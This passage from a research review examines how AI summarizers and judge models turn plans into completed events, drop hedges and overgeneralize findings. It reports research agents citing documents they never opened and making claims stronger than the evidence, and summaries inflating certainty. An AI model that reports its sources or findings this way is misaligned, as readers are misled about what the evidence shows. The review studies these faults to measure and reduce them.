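All four judges were close to guessing on changed meaning. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the models accept more rewording than their annotators, whose standard they describe as moderately harsh, so some of these misses may be differences of opinion. The judges also date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models have come out since, but GPT-5 was a capable model and had been told exactly what to look for. It did much better on viewpoint distortion, which suggests that a narrow, concrete definition helps, because "changed meaning" covers many different faults.

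In another experiment, the team asked the judges to find any kind of invented or distorted content and varied the list of error types in the prompt. TofuEval's list, which names tense and modality, did not improve the verdicts on whole summaries from GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 scored 66.1% with a basic instruction and 62.9% with the list. This is weak evidence against using such lists, because the correct answers followed DIAL-SUMMER's definitions, so a judge that flagged something only TofuEval counts as an error would have been marked wrong.

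### Checklists that ask about planned events

A judge can also answer many narrow questions about a summary instead of one broad one. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, had a language model write 30 such questions in five groups of six. Question 12, which describes a modality flip almost exactly, is whether the summary presents an action as having happened when the source calls it "planned, proposed, or speculative". One group is about certainty and includes a question about missing hedges such as "may" and "suggests".

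The judge answers each question with a score from 1 to 10. The program averages the scores in each of the five groups, and a small neural network turns the averages into a verdict. The researchers train the network on English summaries labelled by people, then apply it to other languages without further training.

The checklist method averaged 74.9% balanced accuracy on news summaries in eight languages other than English, with a large Qwen model as the judge. A single direct question averaged 70.1%, and the best rival checklist averaged 72.0%. The method helped most in French and Spanish, but the single question did better in Burmese.

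Sheth and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so the gain may have little to do with the questions about certainty. Averaging could also weaken the signal from question 12. The hall's closure on 3 June was a definite plan, so a summary that reports it as finished hasn't dropped any hedge and might pass most of the certainty questions. Suppose question 12 gets a 10, meaning a clear yes, and the other five in its group get a 1. The group's average would be 2.5, not far above the 1 that a faultless summary would get. The network might learn that 2.5 is a warning sign, but someone who mainly cares about flips would do better to check the answer to question 12 directly.

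The checklist also has at least four questions outside the certainty group that test, in slightly different words, whether the summary presents something speculative as definite. A summary that drops a "possibly" can therefore lose points on several questions, while one that reports a definite plan as done can lose points on few.

### A test that changes only an event's status

Neither DIAL-SUMMER nor the checklist study gives a score for tense and modality alone. A minimal-pair test would provide one. It uses two summary sentences that are as alike as possible, except that one keeps the event's status and the other changes it. If a checker accepts both, it has missed the change. These pairs are based on the village hall minutes:

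| What changes | Source | Faithful summary | Flipped summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | Repairs will shut the hall from 3 June. | The hall will close on 3 June. | The hall closed on 3 June. |
| Aspect | At noon, volunteers were halfway through repainting the kitchen. | Volunteers were repainting the kitchen. | Volunteers repainted the kitchen. |
| Modality | The builder has permission to begin the roof. | The builder may start on the roof. | The builder started on the roof. |
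| Negation | The supplier still has the forty chairs. | The supplier has not sent the chairs. | The supplier has sent the chairs. |
| Hedge | The damp could be due to a leak. | A leak possibly caused the damp. | A leak caused the damp. |
| Verb of planning | Ms Okafor asked for a new boiler. | Ms Okafor proposed replacing the boiler. | Ms Okafor replaced the boiler. |

The faithful sentences don't copy their sources. If they did, a checker could pass by matching words, without registering whether anything had happened.

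The test could run as follows:

1. Show the checker the source with one summary sentence at a time, in random order, so that it can't compare the two versions.
2. Count a pair as passed only if the checker accepts the faithful sentence and rejects the flipped one. A program that accepts everything then scores 0%, and one that guesses scores 25%.
3. Add a second source in which the event did happen, such as "Repairs shut the hall from 3 June". Now "The hall closed on 3 June" is correct and "The hall will close on 3 June" is wrong. This catches a checker that simply distrusts the past tense.
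4. Add a harmless change of similar size, such as "shut" for "close", and an ordinary factual error, such as "5 June" for "3 June". A checker that accepts the new verb and rejects the new date, but accepts "closed", has a specific problem with event status.
5. Report each row of the table separately, because a checker may notice a missing "not" and overlook a missing "possibly".

Step 3 has to account for aspect. If volunteers repainted the kitchen, they were also repainting it, so the checker should accept both summaries of the second source. De Marneffe, Manning and Potts found that readers often disagree about how likely a hedged event is, so the test should use only pairs that several people have judged the same way.

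Scoring by pairs, where a checker must judge both the faithful sentence and its flipped version correctly, makes a lenient checker easier to spot. A checker that accepts 96 of 100 faithful sentences and rejects 30 of 100 flipped ones is right 63% of the time, which sounds mediocre but better than guessing. However, it can pass at most 30 of the 100 pairs, and a program that guessed would pass about 25.

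Researchers can put a similar test to the summarizer itself. Wang and colleagues did so in 2022 with a method called FacEval. Instead of reading what a model writes, FacEval calculates how likely the model would be to write each of two given summaries of a chat. For a summary of *L* words or word pieces, the score is

score = (1/*L*) × [log P(word 1) + log P(word 2) + … + log P(word *L*)]

where each probability takes into account the chat and the words so far. Dividing by *L* keeps longer summaries from scoring lower just because they are longer. Suppose that a model gives "Amanda has texted Larry" a score of −0.8 and "Amanda will text Larry" a score of −0.6. The score closer to zero marks the likelier sentence, so the model prefers the wrong one. FacEval's result for a model is the share of such comparisons in which the correct summary wins.

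Wang and colleagues made their faulty summaries by swapping speakers, names, pronouns, dates and numbers, and by adding or removing "not". Only adding or removing "not" affects an event's status, but the method would work equally well for swapping "has texted" and "will text". They report that FacEval is a good guide to how factual a model's summaries are. However, they had deliberately made some of the tested models worse by training them on chats altered with the same kinds of edits, so part of the agreement came from the test's design.

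Paired summaries can also help explain why a judge model misses an error. *Beyond Scores* (2026) uses clean and corrupted summaries of the same article, with every changed word recorded, to trace where two judge models detect an error and how that information reaches the final score. Applied to pairs that differ only in event status, the method could show whether a judge fails to detect the change from "may start" to "started", or detects it but gives the same score anyway. Developers might address the first problem with better training examples and the second with clearer instructions.

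A checker that scores well on invented pairs may still miss flips in real summaries. In FRANK, entailment checkers did better on the errors of older news summarizers than on those of newer ones. Pagnoni and colleagues concluded that the artificial mistakes used to train the checkers were more like the older systems' errors. Flips in real summaries can also be less clear-cut than the ones in the table, as in the summary that said a judge "has allowed" students to "potentially graduate". A good test set would therefore include flips that people have found in summaries by current models, each paired with a corrected version that changes as few words as possible.

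## Training summarizers against these errors

Besides checking finished summaries for errors, researchers have tried to train summarizers to make fewer of them. They have worked mostly on wrong names and invented details, and few have measured whether their training changes how often summarizers report planned or conditional actions as completed.

### What ordinary training rewards

In ordinary training, a model reads a source text and predicts a human-written reference summary one word at a time. The penalty, called cross-entropy loss, depends on how much probability the model gave to each word the human chose:

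L = −Σ log P(t_l | t_<l, D)

Here D is the source text, t_l is the *l*-th word of the reference, and t_<l is all the words before it. Training adjusts the model to reduce L.

The loss does not depend on which wrong words the model favours. Suppose the reference reads "A leak may have caused the damp", and a model gives "may" a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the other 0.6 over "might" and "could", it will write something equally accurate. If it puts the whole 0.6 on "caused", it will usually state the guess as fact. The loss for this word is −log 0.4, or 0.92 (using natural logarithms), in both cases.

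Getting one small verb right also lowers the loss only a little. Raising the probability of "may" from 0.4 to 0.9 would lower it by 0.81, compared with 2.89 for raising the probability of a hard-to-guess name from 0.05 to 0.9.

An inaccurate reference summary can train a model to make the error. In the chat where Amanda has just texted Larry, the human-written summary reads "Amanda needs to contact Larry". Suppose that after the word "Amanda", a model gives "has" a probability of 0.7 and "needs" only 0.1. "Has" fits the chat, but the model's penalty is 2.30 because the reference uses "needs". If the two probabilities were swapped, the penalty would be only 0.36, so training pushes the model towards the mistake.

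Removing flawed reference summaries from the training data doesn't necessarily make a summarizer more accurate. In *CLIFF*, Cao and Wang (2021) tested a model trained only on news examples that passed an automatic check for errors. Its summaries scored slightly lower on factual consistency than those of an ordinarily trained model (32.3 against 33.1 on QuestEval, which evaluates summaries by generating and answering questions), and they matched the references less closely. Cao and Wang argue that the problem is the training objective. Ordinary training shows a model only the summaries it should write, so the model may never learn to tell them from wrong ones.

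### Deliberately wrong sentences

*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that generated wrong sentences to train the FactCC checker. The program picked a random auxiliary verb, such as "was" or "has", in a sentence from a news article and added "not" or "n't", or removed the negation if there already was one. It also swapped names, numbers and pronouns, and paraphrased some sentences to provide correct examples. This produced just over a million training examples without human labelling.

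The method worked fairly well for its time. On 503 hand-labelled summary sentences, FactCC had a balanced accuracy of 74%, while the same kind of model trained on existing entailment or fact-checking data scored about 52%.

But adding "not" is a poor imitation of a modality flip. In one example, "Snow was predicted later in the weekend for Atlanta" became "Snow wasn't predicted", which changes whether anyone made a forecast. A summarizer that turns plans into events would be more likely to write "Snow fell in Atlanta", which none of FactCC's rules can produce. The rule can also produce a false label when the sentence contains "may". "The board may not approve the merger" can be true at the same time as "The board may approve the merger", yet the program would mark it as wrong.

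### Contrastive training

Kryściński and colleagues trained a checker, while CLIFF and CONFIT use wrong summaries to train the summarizer itself, through contrastive learning. The model represents each summary internally as a vector, or long list of numbers. Contrastive learning pulls the vectors of correct summaries together and pushes those of wrong summaries away.

Cao and Wang used the reference summary and a version of it translated into German and back as correct examples. They made wrong examples by swapping names, by blanking out names or phrases for a model to refill, and by having a summarizer rewrite the end of a reference summary. They also collected summaries in which the model had given a low probability to a name or number. This last method doesn't check verbs, so it would miss a summary whose only error was "has started" instead of "may start".

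Three judges compared the results on 100 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. They rated summaries from the version trained on low-confidence output as more factual than the ordinarily trained model's in 31.3% of comparisons, less factual in 7.0%, and tied in the rest. In one published example, the ordinarily trained model wrote that a politician "has agreed to pay compensation", while the CLIFF model wrote that he "has been ordered to apologise and pay compensation". Being ordered to pay is different from agreeing to pay, but Cao and Wang credit their model only with getting the name of a regiment right.

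CONFIT, which Tang and colleagues designed for summaries of chats and meetings, minimizes this total:

J(θ) = L + αL_con + βL_self

- θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the model.
- L is the ordinary loss.
- L_con is the contrastive loss.
- L_self is a speaker loss. The program picks pairs of words or utterances from the chat, and the model has to work out whether the same person said both.
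- α and β set how much the two extra losses count.

The contrastive loss is

L_con = −Σ log [ exp(cos(c_i, c_j)) / Σ_k exp(cos(c_i, c_k)) ]

where c_i and c_j are the vectors of two correct summaries, and the c_k are those of the summaries being compared with c_i. The term "cos" is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. CLIFF uses nearly the same formula and states that the sum over *k* includes correct summaries as well as wrong ones, so the example below does too.

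*Manufactured Confidence* (2026), a paper on the memory of AI systems, provides realistic similarities. Its measurements compare the sentence "Alice's clearance is admin" with variants of it, using a search model. A paraphrase that was just as confident scored 0.90, a version with "probably" 0.91, and a negated version 0.78. A summarizer's vectors would give different values, but these are good enough for an illustration. Suppose the three summaries are:

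- reference: "A leak possibly caused the damp"
- correct paraphrase: "The damp was possibly due to a leak" (similarity to the reference 0.90)
- wrong summary: "A leak caused the damp" (similarity to the reference 0.91)

One training step then goes like this:

1. The program calculates exp(0.90) = 2.460 and exp(0.91) = 2.484.
2. The paraphrase's share of the total is 2.460 / (2.460 + 2.484) = 0.498. The loss is −log 0.498, or 0.698.
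3. The program adjusts the model to bring the paraphrase closer and move the wrong summary away. Suppose the similarities become 0.95 and 0.86.
4. The paraphrase's share rises to 0.522, and the loss falls to 0.649.

The model would learn less from a crude mistake. An unrelated sentence scored 0.52 in the same measurements. Using it as the wrong summary would give a starting loss of only 0.521, because the model already keeps it well apart from the reference. Flips are good training material because they are wrong but the model places them close to the truth. The model's vectors also contain information it can learn from. In *Manufactured Confidence*, a simple classifier using the same vectors separated hedged from confident sentences perfectly, despite their high overall similarity.

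CONFIT's own wrong examples rarely turn a planned or conditional action into a completed one. The program creates them by swapping nouns with each other, swapping verbs with each other, or having a model summarize a damaged copy of the chat. Tang and colleagues write that the verb swaps address errors of circumstance and, "to a lesser extent", tense and modality. For example, swapping the verbs in "The secretary cancelled the chairs and the builder may start on the roof" gives "The secretary start the chairs and the builder may cancelled on the roof". The "may" is still next to the builder, and a model could reject the sentence on grammar alone, without learning anything about whether work on the roof has begun.

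### What CONFIT changed

CONFIT improved summaries by the usual measures. On chats, scores on one version of ROUGE rose by 0.6 points for BART, 4.8 for Pegasus and 3.0 for T5. On meetings, they rose by 2 to 4 points. People's average rating of the chat summaries for faithfulness, on a scale of 1 to 10, rose from 5.5 to 7.3 for BART, from 6.3 to 6.8 for Pegasus and from 5.4 to 6.9 for T5. The averages for meetings rose by 0.6 to 0.8. Most of the raters were the researchers themselves, but they didn't know which model had written which summary.

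The counts for individual errors are less encouraging. The table shows how many summaries contained each error before and after CONFIT training.

| Error type | Chats (of 100): BART | Pegasus | T5 | Meetings (of 20): BART | Pegasus | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 2 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | 0 → 1 | 2 → 2 |
| Modality | 6 → 1 | 3 → 5 | 5 → 8 | 2 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 4 → 2 |
| Negation | 4 → 1 | 7 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 4 → 3 | 1 → 3 | 5 → 0 |
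| Wrong reference | 37 → 17 | 25 → 18 | 46 → 13 | 7 → 6 | 7 → 6 | 10 → 10 |

With training, the number of chat summaries with a wrong reference fell from 108 to 48 across the three models. The number with negation errors fell from 12 to 4, and the number with tense errors fell from 7 to 4. The number with modality errors stayed at 14.

BART's drop from six modality errors to one could easily be luck. If training made no difference, seven errors would split at least that unevenly about one time in eight. The increases for Pegasus and T5 are also small enough to be chance. CONFIT clearly reduced confusion about who did what, which both the noun swaps and the speaker loss were meant to do, but there is no good evidence that it reduced modality errors.

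### What a better wrong example looks like

*AMRFact* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to generate fluent but false sentences that change an event's status. A program converts a correct summary into a graph of its meaning, edits the graph and turns it back into a sentence. In one example, removing the concept "consider" from a sentence about Donald Trump and the special counsel Robert Mueller produced a sentence saying that Trump "has said he will fire" Mueller. Another edit changes permission to obligation.

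The program then drops new sentences that the original entails, because they aren't wrong, and those that differ too much from the article. The entailment filter would be useful for changes of aspect, because it would drop harmless changes, such as from "was pushing a cart" to "pushed a cart", but keep changes such as from "was building a house" to "built a house".

Qiu and colleagues used these sentences to train a checker. As in FRANK, modality is only one kind of circumstance error, and all circumstance errors together made up 10.6% of the data, so few of the sentences involved modality. But the same method could give a summarizer better training examples than verb swaps do. In the builder example, it could pair "The builder may start on the roof" with "The builder started on the roof".

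Such a training set would need errors in both directions. If every wrong summary reported a plan as done, a model could lower its loss just by avoiding the past tense. Some sources should therefore say that the builder has started, with "may start" as the wrong summary. The correct summaries also need checking against the source, or a faulty reference like "Amanda needs to contact Larry" would go into the training set as the right answer.

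### Penalizing only the wrong words

Contrastive learning treats a whole summary as wrong, even if only one verb is wrong. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, penalized only the unfaithful words. They also argued that artificial mistakes like those in CLIFF and CONFIT don't resemble the errors language models make. So they collected about 112,000 summaries from four small models and had GPT-4o mark any words that the source didn't support.

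Unlikelihood training worked most consistently. It penalizes each marked word by −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that word. If a model gives "started" a probability of 0.6 where the source supports only "may start", the penalty is 0.92. If the probability drops to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.11. Correct words such as "builder" and "roof" carry no penalty.

This method suits modality flips well because the error is often only a word or two long. On chats, it raised the average consistency score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from 4.58 to 4.75 out of 5.

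However, GPT-4o both marked the errors and gave the scores, so the result depends heavily on its judgment. Huang and colleagues also treated any summary without marked words as a good example. If GPT-4o failed to notice that a plan had become a completed action, the summarizer would have learned to repeat the error. This is a risk because language models used as judges have often missed changes of meaning.

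### Preference pairs and reinforcement learning

Much of the recent work uses direct preference optimization, or DPO. The model sees two summaries of the same source, one marked as better, and the loss is

−log σ(β × (gain for the better summary − gain for the worse one))

Each gain is how much training has raised the log-probability of that summary. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how sensitive the loss is to the difference. Words the two summaries share at the start cancel out, so with "The builder may start on the roof" and "The builder started on the roof", the loss depends only on the words after "The builder".

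Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, trained summarizers on pairs of nearly identical summaries. They made some pairs by taking the two summaries to which a model gave the highest probability. Two automatic checkers then chose the better summary, and the researchers discarded the pair if the checkers disagreed. On the BBC collection, this training raised BART's AlignScore from 61.9 to 86.6, but a small Llama 3.2 model improved only from 86.1 to 88.7.

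Pairs that differ by a word or two could be ideal for teaching event status, but only if the checkers score the correct version higher. One of the two checkers measures the similarity between sentence vectors. Hedged and confident sentences can be almost as similar as paraphrases, as in the figures for Alice's clearance, so this checker could easily score the wrong version higher. Ye and colleagues sorted the remaining errors into types, but none of the types covered tense or modality.

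In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) created the worse summaries for preference training by replacing names and adding unsupported information. For the smallest model they tested, preference training raised the share of faithful statements from 72% to 77%, while ordinary training raised it to 73%. For a model with seven billion parameters, both kinds of training raised it from 95% to 96%. When the worse summaries contained only replaced names, the smallest model reached only 71%. Training on one kind of error may therefore do little to prevent others, so examples with wrong names may not teach a model to keep words like "may".

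The choice of preferences also matters. Ye and colleagues found that models trained on people's overall preferences wrote less faithful summaries of Reddit posts than ordinarily trained ones. BART's AlignScore, for example, was 73.1 instead of 84.9. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) reports a similar problem outside summarization. Standard DPO raised one model's hallucination rate from 18.2% to 23.8%, which the paper attributes to a preference for fluent, confident answers. If people or automated judges prefer "A leak caused the damp" to the hedged version, preference training could make flips more common.

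Reinforcement learning scores a model's own summaries and makes high-scoring ones more likely. In *MaxIM* (2026), a method for summaries that a model keeps updating, the reward combines task success with two scores for the summary, one for keeping enough information and a lower-weighted one for consistency. The reward has no separate term for whether an action was completed, so the model would lose reward for reporting a planned or conditional action as completed only if the error lowered the consistency score.

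No known published training method specifically targets planned-to-done errors. Existing methods could be adapted, but no one has measured how well they would work. Most published experiments used small models, and the gains in *TrueBrief* shrank as models grew, so the benefit for today's largest models is especially uncertain.

### The model's doubt and the source's doubt

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) also trains models to hedge, but the hedges are meant to show how sure a model is of its own answers. The researchers asked a model each question ten times and measured how often its answers agreed. They added a matching hedge, such as "possible" for agreement of around half or "certain" for more than 90%, and trained the model on the results. On a scale where 0.5 means the hedges are unrelated to the model's consistency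 and 1 means they match it perfectly, one model improved from 0.52 to 0.78.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) pursue the same goal with reinforcement learning. Their models learn to give a confidence score for each sentence, and earn more reward for correctly judging how well those scores match the models' consistency. Another model then turns the scores into hedges.

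These papers use "faithful" to mean faithful to the model, but a summary has to be faithful to its source, and the two can conflict. If a model summarizes the village hall minutes ten times and writes "A leak caused the damp" every time, its answers agree completely. Eikema and colleagues' method would then train it to present the claim as certain, although the committee was only guessing. If a long document clearly states that the roof is finished but the model keeps misreading it, the answers would vary, and the method would train the model to add a hedge that the source doesn't contain.

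### Over-hedging and copying

Training against flips might teach a model to add "may" to every statement. CONFIT's figures can't rule this out because its modality category covers any mismatch in words like "may" and "should". Some of T5's eight errors in that category could be hedges that the model added.

A more cautious prompt can make a model keep many more of the source's hedges without adding many of its own. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested this on clinical text. With the more cautious prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the uncertainty of 62.5% of the findings it retained, up from 43.3%. The test's apparent measure of over-hedging hardly changed, going from 1.73% to 1.78%. But training changes a model more permanently than a prompt does, so it could have different side effects.

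A model may also avoid mistakes by writing less. Ye and colleagues had ChatGPT compare their summaries with those of ordinarily trained models, and it chose the ordinary ones in seven of eight comparisons, mainly because they had more detail. Lakara and colleagues found that shorter summaries tend to score as more faithful, so they also scored completeness. But CONFIT training reduced the number of chat summaries that were missing information, from 55 to 44 of 100 for BART, from 56 to 50 for Pegasus and from 63 to 48 for T5.

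There is less evidence on copying, because these studies focus more on accuracy and overall quality than on how much wording the summaries share with their sources. A model could pass most checkers by copying whole sentences. Copying would often preserve an event's status, except where the model leaves out a neighbouring sentence that states a condition.

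## 2025: summaries of research that drop hedges and change tense

Most of the training studies used news articles or conversations. Summaries of scientific papers need separate attention because readers need to know how firmly and how widely a finding holds before they can use it. Certainty inflation means restating a hedged claim as a firmer one, as when "the drug may help" becomes "the drug helps". A summary that keeps every hedge can still overgeneralize by presenting what happened in one study as what generally happens.

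Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for such overgeneralizations in 4,900 summaries by ten language models. The models summarized 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. Some models also summarized 100 full-length medical articles. Four of the models were in wide use in January 2024, and the researchers tested six newer ones in March 2025.

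### Three ways to overgeneralize

A summary can broaden a finding by dropping the quantifier or other words that limit it to the people studied. This leaves a generic, a statement about a whole category, such as "children like sweets". An abstract on climate disinformation reported that it "had strong detrimental effects on participants' climate change beliefs". ChatGPT-4 wrote that it "significantly undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change", which turned a result about the participants into a claim about people in general.

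A summary can also change a finding from the past tense to the present. In one trial, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of one kind of early heartbeat than avoiding caffeine. In ChatGPT-3.5's summary, coffee "does not significantly increase" these heartbeats. The change of tense turns a result from one trial into a general claim about coffee.

Other summaries turned a description into advice. One abstract described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" in patients who already had heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" for such patients.

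Two specialists coded each text as "generalized" if its conclusions had at least one of these features, and otherwise as "restricted". A third person, who didn't know who or what had written each text, coded 100 of them. Peters and Chin-Yee report kappas between 0.79 and 0.95, which indicate close agreement. The coders judged only whether a text made a broader claim, not whether the claim was true.

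These changes present a completed observation as a general fact or a recommendation. They don't present a planned action as a completed one, because the studies had already taken place.

### Which models overgeneralized

Peters and Chin-Yee report their main results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome in two groups. The odds are the chance that the outcome happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds of a generalized conclusion were twice as high in the models' summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts, and 6.7 times as high in their summaries of full articles as in the articles.

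For the full articles, the researchers also had human-written summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts write for other experts. These summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. The odds for the models' summaries were 4.85 times those for the human ones (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Peters and Chin-Yee point out that press officers might have done worse than these experts.

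Odds ratios can make a difference sound larger than it is. Llama 3.3's odds ratio against the original abstracts was 39, but on the medical abstracts, the share of texts with a generalized conclusion rose about 4.5-fold, from 20% to 89%. The table shows these counts out of 100 medical abstracts. The accuracy prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
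|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 | 51 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 | 89 | 93 |

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that six of the ten models overgeneralized, and that GPT-3.5 and the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. But the evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not overgeneralize is weak. It produced twice as many generalized conclusions as the original abstracts contained, almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5, which they count among the six. The p-values were 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5, and neither meets the stricter threshold of 0.025 that the researchers set for this analysis.

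Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion overall, and raised them for every model that received both prompts except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A prompt that told models to "take a deep breath" and work step by step made no significant difference. The odds were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are.

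Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the accuracy prompt may have backfired, as telling people not to think of a pink elephant does, though they haven't tested this. Summary length is another possible explanation. A single broad claim was enough to make a whole summary count as generalized, and the analysis did not adjust for length. If models wrote more when asked to be accurate, that alone could have raised the count.

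The newer models also tended to do worse than the older ones. The researchers' main explanation is that developers train models on human ratings, and raters may prefer confident answers that apply widely. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that training on people's overall preferences made summaries of Reddit posts less faithful. As further support, Peters and Chin-Yee note that ChatGPT-4.5, then a preview version, overgeneralized less than most of the new models. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a finished product, overgeneralized even less. They also suggest that models may have learned to overgeneralize from scientists, who often do it in their own papers.

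### When the present tense is an error

Tense affects these results more than the three categories suggest. Peters and Chin-Yee define a generic as a present-tense statement, and advice such as "should be considered" is also in the present tense. A text with any present-tense finding therefore counts as generalized, and the other two categories add little to the total. In the detailed counts for the four older models, the number of summaries that overgeneralized always equals the number that changed from past to present tense.

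Scientists' own use of the present tense varies a lot between fields. Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had a generalized conclusion, but the study's totals imply that 88 of the 100 from general science journals did. When the four older models summarized the general science abstracts with the simple prompt, between 83 and 91 of each model's summaries had one, so the rate hardly changed. Almost all of the increase for these models came from medicine, where top journals commonly prefer the past tense. The general science abstracts left little room for an increase, but the difference still suggests that much of what the study measured is a convention about tense.

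*AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch's blog post responding to the study, makes a broader version of this objection, arguing that abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper and that scientists go well beyond them when they discuss what their results mean. Readers may want some of that interpretation in a summary. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad claims are often justified, but argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get the text's own claims. This is the better standard for faithfulness, though it doesn't show how many of the changes would mislead anyone.

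One way to separate style from error is to put the summary's verbs back into the past tense and compare it with the source again. The sentence about coffee would then closely match the original. It also began with "The results suggest", so readers could tell it was an inference from a study.

Llama 3.3's summary of a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. The abstract's conclusion was that either of two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, in young people with the disease who were already on certain other treatments or none. Changing "is" to "was" in the summary would not correct it, because it would still omit the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and still include a claim about safety that was not in the conclusion.

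Changing only the tense can be a serious error when a finding describes something temporary. If a survey in 2020 found that most hospitals were short of masks, a 2026 summary that reads "most hospitals are short of masks" is probably false. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret generics differently, so the audience matters too.

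The distinction affects one of Peters and Chin-Yee's proposed remedies, a hidden instruction from developers to report results in the past tense. Under their definitions, this instruction could bring a model's score close to zero even if its summaries still left out doses and time limits. It might also cause modality flips if a model applied it to a follow-up study that the researchers had only planned.

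### Results on newer systems

No known replication covers the models of late 2026. Grawitch tried the three prompts on the researchers' own article with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not reliably see the same generalizations, but calls this anecdotal.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), a larger study, measures a related fault in AI systems that search for documents and write long reports with citations. A conclusion is "smoothed" if it is stronger or broader than the cited documents support. Language models collect evidence for and against each conclusion, and another model scores the smoothing from 1 (none) to 5. Scores of 3 or more count as materially misleading.

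On one set of research questions, 29% of the conclusions from OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna scored 3 or more, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The Claude models did worse than OpenAI's here, the reverse of the general pattern in 2025, so a good result on one of these measures may not carry over to the other. The percentages are probably too high, because a human annotator gave 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the judge model scored that high.

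Some conclusions that lose their hedges come close to presenting unfinished work as finished. One report stated that a machine-learning technique "fundamentally resolves" the problem of uneven data, when the evidence showed only that the technique can reduce the problem.

Singha Roy and colleagues also tested instructions to match claims to the evidence, which alone made little difference to Luna and a moderate difference to Sonnet 5. The systems often cited pages they had never opened. Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited, and Sonnet 5 only 2%. When the models received both the instructions and the full documents, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5 (on a slightly smaller set of questions).

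Asking a model to be careful therefore doesn't always backfire as it did in 2025. It may help to tell the model to match its claims to the evidence, not just to avoid mistakes.

### Following hedges from source to summary

Peters and Chin-Yee did not measure lost hedges, and the overgeneralized claims they found often still contained words like "suggests" or "may". In *Aligning Uncertainty*, Kolagar and Zarcone (2024) directly compared expressions of uncertainty in articles and their summaries. They had GPT-4 summarize 150 articles from an education news site and a blog about habits, reducing each from 600 to 700 words to no more than 200. GPT-4 then labelled the uncertain expressions in the articles and summaries, using five types from earlier research on hedge detection.

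For each labelled passage in a summary, a program found the most similar passage in the article and checked whether the two had the same type of label. The table shows the results.

| Type | Example | Labels in summaries | Matched in article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | "It may be raining" | 356 | 243 |
| Dynamic | "I have to go" | 55 | 31 |
| Doxastic | "He believes that the Earth is flat" | 89 | 61 |
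| Investigation | "We examined the role of" a protein | 97 | 79 |
| Condition | "If it rains, we'll stay in" | 35 | 12 |

Overall, 67% of the labels in the summaries had a match in the corresponding passages of the articles, but the summaries reproduced only 49% of the labels in those passages. Only about a third of conditions matched, whether counted from the summaries or from the articles, though there were few of them.

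Based on the average lengths that Kolagar and Zarcone report, the articles had about 15 uncertain expressions per 1,000 words and the summaries had about 27, so the earlier figures don't show that GPT-4 simply removed uncertainty. GPT-4 often seems to have used a different kind of hedge from the one in the matching part of the article.

The method would also miss the clearest cases of certainty inflation. It starts from summary passages that contain an uncertain expression, so it would skip a sentence like "A leak caused the damp", which has lost its hedge. The labels are unreliable too. Linguists who checked 15 articles judged 58.8% of GPT-4's labelling correct. After GPT-4 revised its work using their corrections, they checked two more articles and judged about 80% of the labelling correct.

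The paraphrasing experiment by Belem and colleagues is more direct evidence of certainty inflation, because it compared each claim with its own restatement.

### Fewer hedges in scientific abstracts

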